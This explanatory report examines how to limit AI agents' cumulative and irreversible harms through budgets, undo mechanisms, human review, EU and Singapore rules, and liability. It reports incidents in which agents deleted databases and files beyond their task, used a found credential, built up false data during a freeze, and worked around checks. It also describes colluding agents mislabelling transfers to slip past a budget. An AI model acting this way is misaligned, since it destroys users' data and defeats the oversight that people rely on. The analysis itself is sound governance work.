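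In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. When trading began on 1 August, orders meant for the new software activated the old feature on that server. Without its running total, the feature kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders.

The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in 45 minutes, or almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

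Knight had several safeguards, but none stopped the orders.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | Knight hadn't linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure |
| A tool for monitoring positions | It showed trades only after they happened, sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
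| A limit on order prices | It didn't apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| Automatic error emails | The system sent 97 before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read such messages |

The SEC found that Knight also had no preset firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders, and no adequate check on orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that entered it. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but had no procedure for responding. While the router kept trading, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old feature there too.

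Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The $2 million limit is the most relevant detail for AI agents because it shows that a cumulative cap is useless if exceeding it doesn't block the next operation.

The precedent is less helpful for choosing what to count. Brokers can measure most of their exposure in dollars, and they can sell an unwanted position, even if at a loss. An agent may delete a file, email a customer and sign a contract in the same task, and these actions have no common unit.

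### Charging for the loss that remains

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging each operation for the loss likely to remain after refunds and other remedies. In the paper's simulation, a company has fifty purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $50,000, and it will tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A price alert prompts many of them to buy at once.

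On average, the company can recover three quarters of an order's value. Each order uses budget equal to 52% of its value, which covers the loss in 95% of cases. A $40,000 order therefore uses $20,800. The budget has room for twelve such orders, and the system refuses the thirteenth. The company loses an average of $120,000 on the twelve, or 48% of the loss it will tolerate.

When the company limited only single orders and each agent's rate of buying, it exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Its exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance with fifty agents and reached 48 times with a thousand, although no agent broke a rule. With the shared budget, the company stayed within its tolerance in every run. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the single-order limits, but only $459,000 past the budget.

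Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents when observed losses reach the limit. Even with instant information, exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit, and with a delay it reached 2.2 times the limit. The breaker reacts to completed purchases, whereas the budget reserves the money before each purchase.

The budget also blocks useful work. It allowed all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted. Once the agents had used up the budget, ordinary purchases had to wait until the next period or get separate approval.

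Setting the charges is harder. When the system charged half the correct amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When it charged four times the correct amount, agents completed only 5% of the value they proposed. Overcharging is safer because people will notice the blocked work, while an undercharge stays hidden until the loss occurs.

The budget also depends on correct labels. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The budget also failed when losses shared a cause. When the alert also cut the average recoverable share from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. The researchers knew the true recovery rates in these simulations, but a real company would have to estimate them.

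### Four ways to keep an effect reversible

A cap limits how much an agent can damage, and reversibility reduces how much of that damage lasts. Systems commonly use four methods.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The service hides an item but keeps it for a set period before erasing it | The item is lost if nobody notices within that period |
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy of the data at one moment and can restore it later | Restoring the copy can erase work done since then |
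| Staged change | Proposed changes wait until someone applies them | Work is delayed, and the reviewer may miss the problem |
| Compensating action | A second operation counteracts the first, as a refund does a charge | Some effects of the first operation usually remain |

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a soft delete to its API, which keeps deleted data recoverable for 48 hours. Deletions in the company's dashboard already had the same window, so people had a protection that programs lacked, although programs can delete data much faster. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026), an "overeager agent" can no longer destroy data with a single request.

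Railway also uses staged changes. Abdelwahab explains that a user can deploy several changes from the dashboard together, including a volume deletion. When a user restores a backup, Railway stages that change for review too.

Snapshots are more dependable if the service makes them automatically, since an agent about to make a mistake may not save a copy first. Under a 2026 change described in *Snowpark Container Services job service*, the data company Snowflake takes a snapshot before it deletes certain storage volumes, and later deletes the snapshot. This can add snapshot charges to a customer's bill.

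Soft deletes also have a drawback, because the deleted data still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complains that a deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit and prevented a new deployment. In the storage task, the $2,500 monthly saving would begin only when the recovery period ended. The company would bear a one-time cost of about $167 for a 48-hour recovery period, or $2,500 for a 30-day one.

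The delay also makes the company's postcondition on the monthly bill fail at first. An agent required to satisfy it could permanently erase the deleted copies, which would remove the protection. The company should deny the agent permission to do that, and should check the bill after the recovery period ends.

### Undoing a series of operations

One way to protect a longer task is to hold back its effects. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes a system in which the results of a group of steps take effect outside the group only after they pass validation. If validation fails, the system rolls the steps back or compensates for them.

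Compensation is necessary when some steps have already reached other systems. A 1987 design called a saga pairs each step with an operation that counteracts it. If a later step fails, the system counteracts the completed steps, starting with the most recent. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent has created a customer account and then an invoice, it may have to cancel the invoice before it can remove the account.

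Designs differ in what reverses an AI agent's actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model prepare the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions performed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses ordinary software to log the agent's actions and reverse them in order, without relying on the model to work out what to undo. Such features are still rare in research, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

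Many operations cannot be reliably reversed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They rated 333 as having no lasting effect. Of the other 203, they rated 31 as fully restorable, 18 as compensable at a known and limited cost, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible.

These ratings are provisional. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, 75 of 148 new ratings matched the originals. Most of the rest were higher, meaning the operations seemed harder to undo than first rated.

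Restoring a file exactly can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent changes a file and another person then edits a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's snapshot erased the other person's work every time. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's change. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

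### How often agents recover

Before anyone can undo an operation, they need to know whether it happened. A payment service may charge a customer but lose its connection before confirming the charge. If the agent assumes the charge failed and tries again, the customer pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 tasks with two small open models. Without a fault, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials. When a confirmation went missing in tasks they could otherwise complete, they succeeded in 46.7%. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of all trials. Tests with commercial models found a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

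A better method is to label each request so that the service can recognize a repeat. On the three tasks where the service supported such labels, agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Most of the other services ignored the labels, so across all 12 tasks the recovery rate rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. To enforce a spending cap, the system should count a payment that might have gone through as spent until it finds out whether it did.

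*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's working record back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's external effects. An agent whose record has been cut back may repeat a payment because it no longer has a record of making it.

Agents are also poor at restoring an earlier state on their own. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success, and the strongest open model restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. These results favour designs in which software, rather than the agent, prepares and performs the reversal.

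A person has less need to approve a change that software can reverse, but undo barely reduced the number of approval prompts when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times without saved copies and 1,903 times with them. They considered only additions to private files, and only one in the ordinary runs qualified, so a system that covered more kinds of changes might avoid more prompts.

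### Effects that nobody can recall

Waghmare and Sufi classify a deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because no backup can make someone forget what they have read. A compensating action, such as replacing a leaked password, sometimes helps, but a company can't replace its customers' medical histories.

A cap on the number of messages offers little protection against a leak, because one email can contain an entire database. Counting the confidential records in each message is more useful, if the system can recognize them. Holding outgoing mail for, say, ten minutes can also help, because each message is then a staged change that someone can still cancel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead requires explicit authorization for any action that the system can't compensate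 for.

Delays and caps can themselves cause irreversible harm. Suppose an agent filing a tax return reaches its spending cap at 11:50 PM and pauses before paying the filing fee. If nobody responds by midnight, the company misses the deadline. Caps also don't help when an agent forgets to file, because not filing uses none of its budget.

### Recovery in practice

A recovery window helps only if someone notices the loss before it closes. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 PM on Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 6 PM on Sunday, 15 hours before staff return at 9 AM on Monday. For data that a company opens once a quarter, even a 30-day window may be too short. A program that tries to read every dataset each day would reveal a missing one sooner.

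People also need to know that the recovery procedure works. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway user describes deleting a development database by mistake in summer 2026. The user reattached the volume within the recovery period, but it stayed scheduled for deletion and they couldn't retrieve the data.

Finally, the saved copy has to be stored where the agent's mistake can't affect it. In the accident with the 48,218 live files, the agent also destroyed the stored history the developer could have used to restore them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it only to update page numbers. But Baude recovered the files through Dropbox,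 an online storage service.

A failed backup did much more damage to a Swedish television series in October 2026. The broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 after the production company, Mastiff, lost the finished edit. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

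TV4 changed its explanation during the day. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first claimed to know nothing about an AI agent, then denied that one had acted independently, and finally ruled out AI as the cause. None of the reports independently confirms that an agent deleted the files.

The failed backup is better established, since TV4's programme director acknowledged it, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, so editors can rebuild the season, but TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet as putting the lost work at several hundred days. A working backup would have spared the editors from starting again, whether a person or an agent deleted the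 edit.

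## What law and official guidance require of human overseers

A company that runs agents mostly chooses its own permissions, reviewers and caps, but for some uses the law will also require a person to oversee the system. Huang claims that no major governance framework connects the operations an agent may perform with their outcomes. He argues that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight without specifying the level at which it must operate. He says Singapore's guidance largely depends on identifying risky actions before harm accumulates. He is mostly right that the two texts lack a mechanism for connecting operations with outcomes, but both address outcomes more directly than his summary suggests.

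### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text with amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Article requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer is the organization that uses the system. Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to an agent that shortlists job applicants.

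| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misjudges unusual careers, and notice if the shortlist suddenly shrinks |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Remember that a confident ranking can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 80 measures |
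| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop it without leaving some applicants rejected and others unprocessed |

Nothing in this list requires anyone to approve each operation. The Article comes closest in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

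Most of the stop commands that agents have today fall short of the safe-state requirement. Stopping an agent partway through the move of customer records, for example, would leave some customers missing from the company's application. To meet the requirement, the provider would have to order the steps so that the data is usable wherever the agent stops.

The meaning of "reverse the output" is less clear for an agent. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. A recommendation is easy to reverse before anyone acts on it. But once a hiring agent has emailed a rejection, a recruiter can change the decision in the database and the applicant may still accept another job. On a narrow reading, a button that changes the record is enough, but a broad reading would require a way to prevent or undo the effects, such as holding the emails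 for a day.

### Whether the aim already covers outcomes

The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Huang describes current regulation as framing oversight at the level of operations, but that description doesn't fit this part of Article 14, which concerns outcomes.

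Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 400 of them over 50. The agent shortlists 120 of the 600 younger applicants (20%) and 20 of the older ones (5%). A recruiter who checks the rejections one by one may find a plausible reason for each. Only the totals suggest age discrimination, a risk to a fundamental right and so within the Article's aim.

Article 14 doesn't expressly require the provider to show the recruiter those totals. A provider could argue that an override button beside each name is enough. A regulator could answer that a recruiter who sees one applicant at a time can't detect this anomaly, and that argument fits the Article's stated purpose better. That purpose connects operations to outcomes, but the text leaves the provider to decide who must count, over what period, and how large a difference should trigger action.

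The Article's purpose also excludes many of the losses that agents have caused. The deletion of a business database, for example, is a loss of property, and preventing it isn't among the Article's aims unless the loss also endangers someone's health, safety or rights.

The clause on automation bias has a different weakness, since it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard a duty of awareness would be to enforce. The deployer usually decides how many requests a reviewer handles in an hour. Given the evidence that people often approve prompts without reading them, sending reviewers fewer requests will probably help more than reminding them of the bias.

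### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission describes an agent as something that takes input from its environment and acts in ways that may affect that environment. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents.

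A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a vehicle, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples from that list. The update also notes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision.

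Much therefore depends on what the provider says the system is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

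| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlists job applicants | Usually | Annex III covers employment decisions |
| Writes and tests software, and is sold only for that | Probably not | Annex III doesn't list software development |
| Office assistant sold for any task, with no consistent exclusions | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Its purpose includes high-risk uses |
| General assistant that a bank adapts to score borrowers | Usually | The bank has changed the purpose and takes on a provider's duties |

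A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft treats oversight as something a high-risk system must have. Most software falls outside the category. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its answers to common questions. The agents in the Replit, PocketOS and AWS incidents were coding tools, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to any of them.

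The high-risk duties don't yet apply to anyone, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Systems on the market before a cut-off date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent may soon lose that exemption if its provider keeps replacing the underlying model.

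*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It recommends that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, because different laws apply to different actions. A provider can list the kinds of action an agent's tools allow, such as sending an email or changing a record, but the list won't show the combined effect of a thousand such actions.

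### Singapore's approval points and monitoring

Singapore's approach is more detailed, but it is guidance rather than law. Its digital development minister announced a framework for agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. It dates from May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

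According to the framework, people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it recommends requiring human approval at chosen points. These include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible actions, such as payments or permanent deletions; and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own approval points, such as purchases above a certain amount.

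IMDA also recommends that companies track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take, since a low rejection rate or very quick answers may mean that they are approving without reading. Neither number is conclusive. A low rejection rate may also mean that the agent is usually right, and a reviewer who knows about the measure can reject a few harmless requests to look attentive. Companies could measure attention more directly by occasionally planting a recognizably dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its study of testers.

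For automated monitoring between approvals, the framework suggests alerts when an agent repeats a tool call too often within a set time, statistical methods for spotting unusual sequences of actions, and agents that monitor other agents. A serious alert may halt the work until a person has reviewed the alert. If the approval system fails or no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

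In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has asked companies for information on securing AI agents. Microsoft replied that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a human reviewer, while Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue. The request is not binding, so it does not yet change what American companies must do.

### Reviewing in batches and widening autonomy

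One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can combine approval, later review and autonomy. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, let an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
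|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a selection of the actions in the first group. Dayos reasons that errors there do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This is doubtful for access requests, because withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't undo what an employee has already read, such as a salary list. The person who confirms the agent's proposal may also be the employee who asked for the access, so the confirmation is a poor check on whether they should have it.

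Batch review can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests in two weeks and gets five wrong, and the reviewer reads 50 at random. There is about a 77% chance that the reviewer sees none of the five errors. It would help to read more requests, choose the riskiest ones, or check a total such as how many people can now open each confidential folder.

Dayos says it will reconsider the forbidden group as safeguards prove effective in real use. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, expanded its use of coding agents in a similar way. At first, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tools. It is now adding approved tools and gradually extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

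It is sensible to give an agent more autonomy as evidence accumulates, but a clean record is weaker evidence than people may assume. If an agent completes 300 independent tasks with no serious error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 more tasks would produce roughly 100 serious errors. The estimate also holds only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Summer Yue's agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks before she connected it to her much larger real one.

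### What happens between the checkpoints

The framework does warn of "cascading or compounding effects." In its example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much stock or too little. It advises companies to test whole workflows as well as final results, and to test agents together as well as separately, because agents with different goals can work against each other.

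Most of IMDA's remedies detect the accumulation of actions but don't limit it. An alert for repeated calls would flag an agent that issues 2,000 refunds in an hour, but it could miss one that issues the same number over a month. IMDA also mentions rate limits, but a limit of 100 messages an hour still allows 2,400 a day.

A case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll, does describe a true limit on a total. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a signed credential that, among other things, caps the combined bank transfer. The company sets the cap at total base salary plus a margin, and hardware outside the agent blocks any transfer above it. The cap limits what the company can lose in a month, but it doesn't show that the right employees received the right amounts.

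IMDA presents this as one company's practice, not as a general recommendation. By contrast, the American rule for brokers requires controls that enforce a limit on total exposure. A narrower version of Huang's criticism of Singapore therefore holds, because the framework tells companies to watch for accumulating harm but not to decide in advance how much they will accept. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on aggregate effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization, which may explain why there is so little official guidance on them.

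### Treating an agent as an agent in law

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Huang cites, says AI agents create a new kind of agency problem. In economics, an agency problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may not want the same thing. For example, a homeowner can't tell whether a builder has used cheap materials behind the wall. Principals usually respond by paying for results, monitoring the work, and dismissing or suing an agent who betrays them.

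These remedies work poorly for AI agents, which have no salary to lose and no assets to sue for. Monitoring is still possible, but a person can't keep up with an agent that performs hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one. The law is also harder to apply. A company is generally bound by what its human agent does within the authority it granted, so a court has to decide what that authority was. With a human agent, the court can also ask what a reasonable person would have understood by the instructions. An instruction like "Cut our storage costs" gives a court little evidence of what the company authorized, and the more choices an AI agent makes on its own, the harder it is to say that anyone authorized the result.

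Engin and Hand propose "dimensional governance". As Huang describes it, a system would track in real time how an agent's decision authority, its process autonomy and the accountability for its work change. Regulators or companies could then check whether the agent's cumulative authority is approaching a dangerous threshold.

The PocketOS deletion shows what this might add. The agent gained far more authority when it found a token for the whole account, before it had deleted anything. A system that tracked authority could have paused it then. When a user turns off confirmation prompts, the agent's autonomy also rises and fewer people check its work, even though its permissions stay the same. But authority isn't the same as harm. An agent that deletes all three copies of a dataset uses the same permission each time, so its authority wouldn't change between the first deletion and the last.

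### Who answers for the result

Some people would rather make deployers liable for results and let them choose their own controls. A regulator then doesn't have to choose between tighter permissions, better reviewers and caps. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million in losses to customers, and a $20,000 safeguard would reduce that to 1%. The safeguard cuts expected damages by $40,000 a year, so a company that has to pay for the losses will buy it. Without liability, it would have much less reason to. Liability also works well when losses build up over many operations, because customers claim for the total.

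The argument is weaker if the company can't pay. A company with only $300,000 can lose no more than that, so the same safeguard saves it just $12,000 and isn't worth buying. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, but insurers have little experience pricing the risk of agents' failures. Compensation also arrives after the harm and can't make a patient's leaked medical history private again. Victims can't always prove their case, either. Huang cites a figure that only 28% of organizations using autonomous AI can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person.

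Responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Confirmation prompts could easily produce this result. In Huang's imagined record of forty-seven approvals, the reviewer's name appears beside each one. The record proves that she clicked, but not that she could have foreseen where the operations were leading. A company that wants evidence of oversight therefore has a reason to keep asking for approvals even when they prevent nothing. Similarly, Amazon blamed user error for the AWS incidents, but if an engineer had broader permissions than expected because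 someone else configured the role, blaming the user would miss the cause.

It would be fairer to ask what the reviewer saw, whether she had the time and power to refuse, and who designed the process. IMDA's framework holds both the organization and its human overseers accountable, but also recommends dividing the responsibilities explicitly. At PwC Singapore, for example, one person is responsible for whether an agent that drafts reports is appropriate for its use, a technical team for its design and monitoring, and the people who use the drafts for checking them. This division works for a report because an expert can read it before relying on it, but it would work less well for a shell command with hidden effects.

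### What recent statutes settle

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the fault. A deployer, a toolmaker and a model developer can therefore still blame one another. The statute also doesn't determine whether an employee who approved the operation was careless.

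The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim against software makers for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was at fault. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lost data counts as harm, but not if the data was for professional use. Someone whose family photographs an agent destroys could therefore have a claim, but a business that loses its customer database would have to rely instead on national law and on its contracts with the companies that supplied the model, the coding tool and the storage. IMDA advises deployers to settle in those contracts who is responsible for what, and to reconsider the deployment if the terms leave gaps.

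## Where the views part, and what a combined system would need

Statutes and contracts can determine who pays after a loss, but not which control would have prevented it. One way to compare the five remedies is to apply each to the incidents already described.

### Five incidents against five controls

| | AWS Cost Explorer | PocketOS | Replit | OpenClaw | OpenAI's long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
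| How the harm arose | One decision to delete an environment | One API call | One command deleted the records, while false data built up over days | Many deletions | Unwanted actions at various points in long sessions |
| Narrower permissions | Yes. The role didn't need the right to delete that environment | Yes, if the token had allowed only domain operations | Yes. Removing write access would have enforced the freeze | Yes. The agent only needed to read email | Partly. The model sometimes worked around a check |
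| Automated review | Perhaps, if the reviewer knew that customers were using the environment | Probably. The call named a deletion that nobody had requested | Probably, if the reviewer still had the freeze in its record | Only if the reviewer had kept the instruction that the agent lost | Partly. Some steps may look harmless alone |
| Sequence rules | Probably not. No reported earlier step made the deletion wrong | Probably, with a rule against using credentials found outside the task | Probably, with a rule blocking all changes until the user lifts the freeze | Yes, with a rule requiring recorded approval before any deletion | Probably. A monitor of whole sessions caught more in replays |
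| Agreed outcome | Only if the service had to stay available throughout | Only with a check before the call | It would have exposed the loss and the false data, but prevented the deletion only if checked first | Yes, if software outside the model had enforced the condition | Little. A correct result can follow a forbidden step |
| Caps and undo | Little. Rebuilding the environment took 13 hours | Undo yes, cap no | Undo yes. The rollback worked | Yes. A cap of 20 deletions would have prevented most of the loss | Perhaps, with a cap on attempts after a refusal |

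These judgements assume the best case for every control, in which someone had already written the right rule and the agent had no way around it.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the harm in four of the five cases, more than any other measure. This strongly supports the access-control view, with one reservation. Yue intended to let her agent delete emails once she had approved its suggestions. Read-only access would have protected her inbox, but she would have had to grant broader access for the agent to delete the emails she approved.

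The incidents also weaken the claim that harm mainly accumulates. Huang describes the Replit result as the product of many unchallenged operations. That fits the false data, but a single command deleted the records. At PocketOS, one API call led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In three of the five cases, one command, call or decision caused most of the damage, and only the OpenClaw deletions clearly accumulated. OpenAI says persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, but having more chances for one bad operation is different from many small harms adding up.

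Huang's broader point survives, because the gap between operation and outcome can exist within a single command, as it did in the Replit case.

Five well-known incidents also can't show how common accumulation is. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, observe that the public mostly hears about the most dramatic failures, while companies keep subtler ones to themselves. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a deleted database than about two thousand improper refunds spread over a year.

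### How much a check on the next operation can see

Both sides can accept that a check on the next operation prevents more harm when it also consults recorded state. They still disagree about how often the decisive fact would be in any record a system could keep. In the AWS case, that fact was whether customers were using the service. In the scheduling example, it was what the assistant would have offered in a different run.

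Reid and colleagues describe a harder case, which they call diffuse causation, where many individually reasonable actions interact to cause harm and no single step is decisive. This makes blame difficult to assign, but the harm is not always difficult to prevent. For example, if an agent issues many small refunds, a system that tracks their running total can still block the next one.

Logs of real failures could show how much state reviewers need to recognize harms in time. Researchers would show reviewers each operation alone, then add the agent's path, then the organization's own records, and count how many harms the reviewers caught in time at each level. Hossain and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but on tasks they had constructed. Old logs can't show what an agent would have done after a block. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to take paths nobody anticipated,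 so a full answer would also need trials with live agents.

### Whether people can specify outcomes well enough

Supporters of agreed outcomes say a specification only has to exclude the worst results. Critics reply that the worst results are often the ones nobody thought to list. Experience with coding agents supports the first view, but programming is an unusually easy case. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify software and that its errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and there is no correct answer to compare a long-term plan with.

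Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write postconditions before ordinary tasks and, some months later, to report every result they regretted. If most of the results they seriously regretted broke a written clause, partial specifications would be good enough for much everyday work. The researchers would also need to count the tasks that people abandoned, or gave to an agent without any clauses, because writing the clauses took too long.

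As an intermediate option, Reid and colleagues suggest that companies require approval for each of an agent's plans. Companies usually assess a new system by listing everything it will do, which is impossible for a general-purpose agent. A plan is easier to write than a full specification and tells the approver more than a single command, although the agent may later depart from it.

### Whether any reviewer can keep up

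According to an analysis Huang quotes, human review "does not stop machine-speed failures" and at best explains them afterwards. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best-informed reviewers took roughly 36 seconds per decision. At that speed, a person working without a break can judge about 100 operations an hour, so an agent that performs 200 an hour would need two full-time reviewers. If only one operation in ten needs human review, one reviewer can cover five such agents.

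A model can review every operation, but it may share the agent's blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The comparison used benchmark questions rather than command reviews, but it suggests that a second model adds less protection than you would expect from its error rate.

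Companies could settle much of this themselves by planting dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's study. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under a realistic workload with what they catch when given enough time. The same test should record which operations the agent's developer, the human reviewer and the model reviewer all miss, since more reviewers of the same kind won't help with those.

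### How much damage can be undone

Railway recovered the PocketOS database and Replit's rollback worked, which encourages people who rely on undo. But Waghmare and Sufi rated more than half of the tools with lasting effects as irreversible. That proportion doesn't measure how often agents use each tool. An agent may edit recoverable files a thousand times for each payment it makes, or it may do little except send messages.

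Recovery drills would provide better evidence. A company could damage a copy of its systems in the ways its agents are most likely to, restore the copy, and measure the loss that remains. The measurement should include downtime, because PocketOS's customers went without service even though the data was recovered.

### The seven stages of an action

Even a company that had settled all four questions would still have obligations to the people its agents harm, who need to find out what happened and get it corrected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) follows a single consequential action through seven stages, ending with a challenge from someone it affected. Shi and DiFranzo start from what they call the reduced-supervision paradox, which is that an agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but accountability then depends more heavily on whatever replaces the watching.

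Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources about systems that can act, including 46 research papers, and recorded how clearly each source described the functions involved.

| Stage | Question about the action | Sources with a clear description (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorized it, and within what limits? | 17 |
| Action | Which operation changed something that matters? | 40 |
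| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | 6 |
| Validation | What independent evidence confirmed the result? | 4 |
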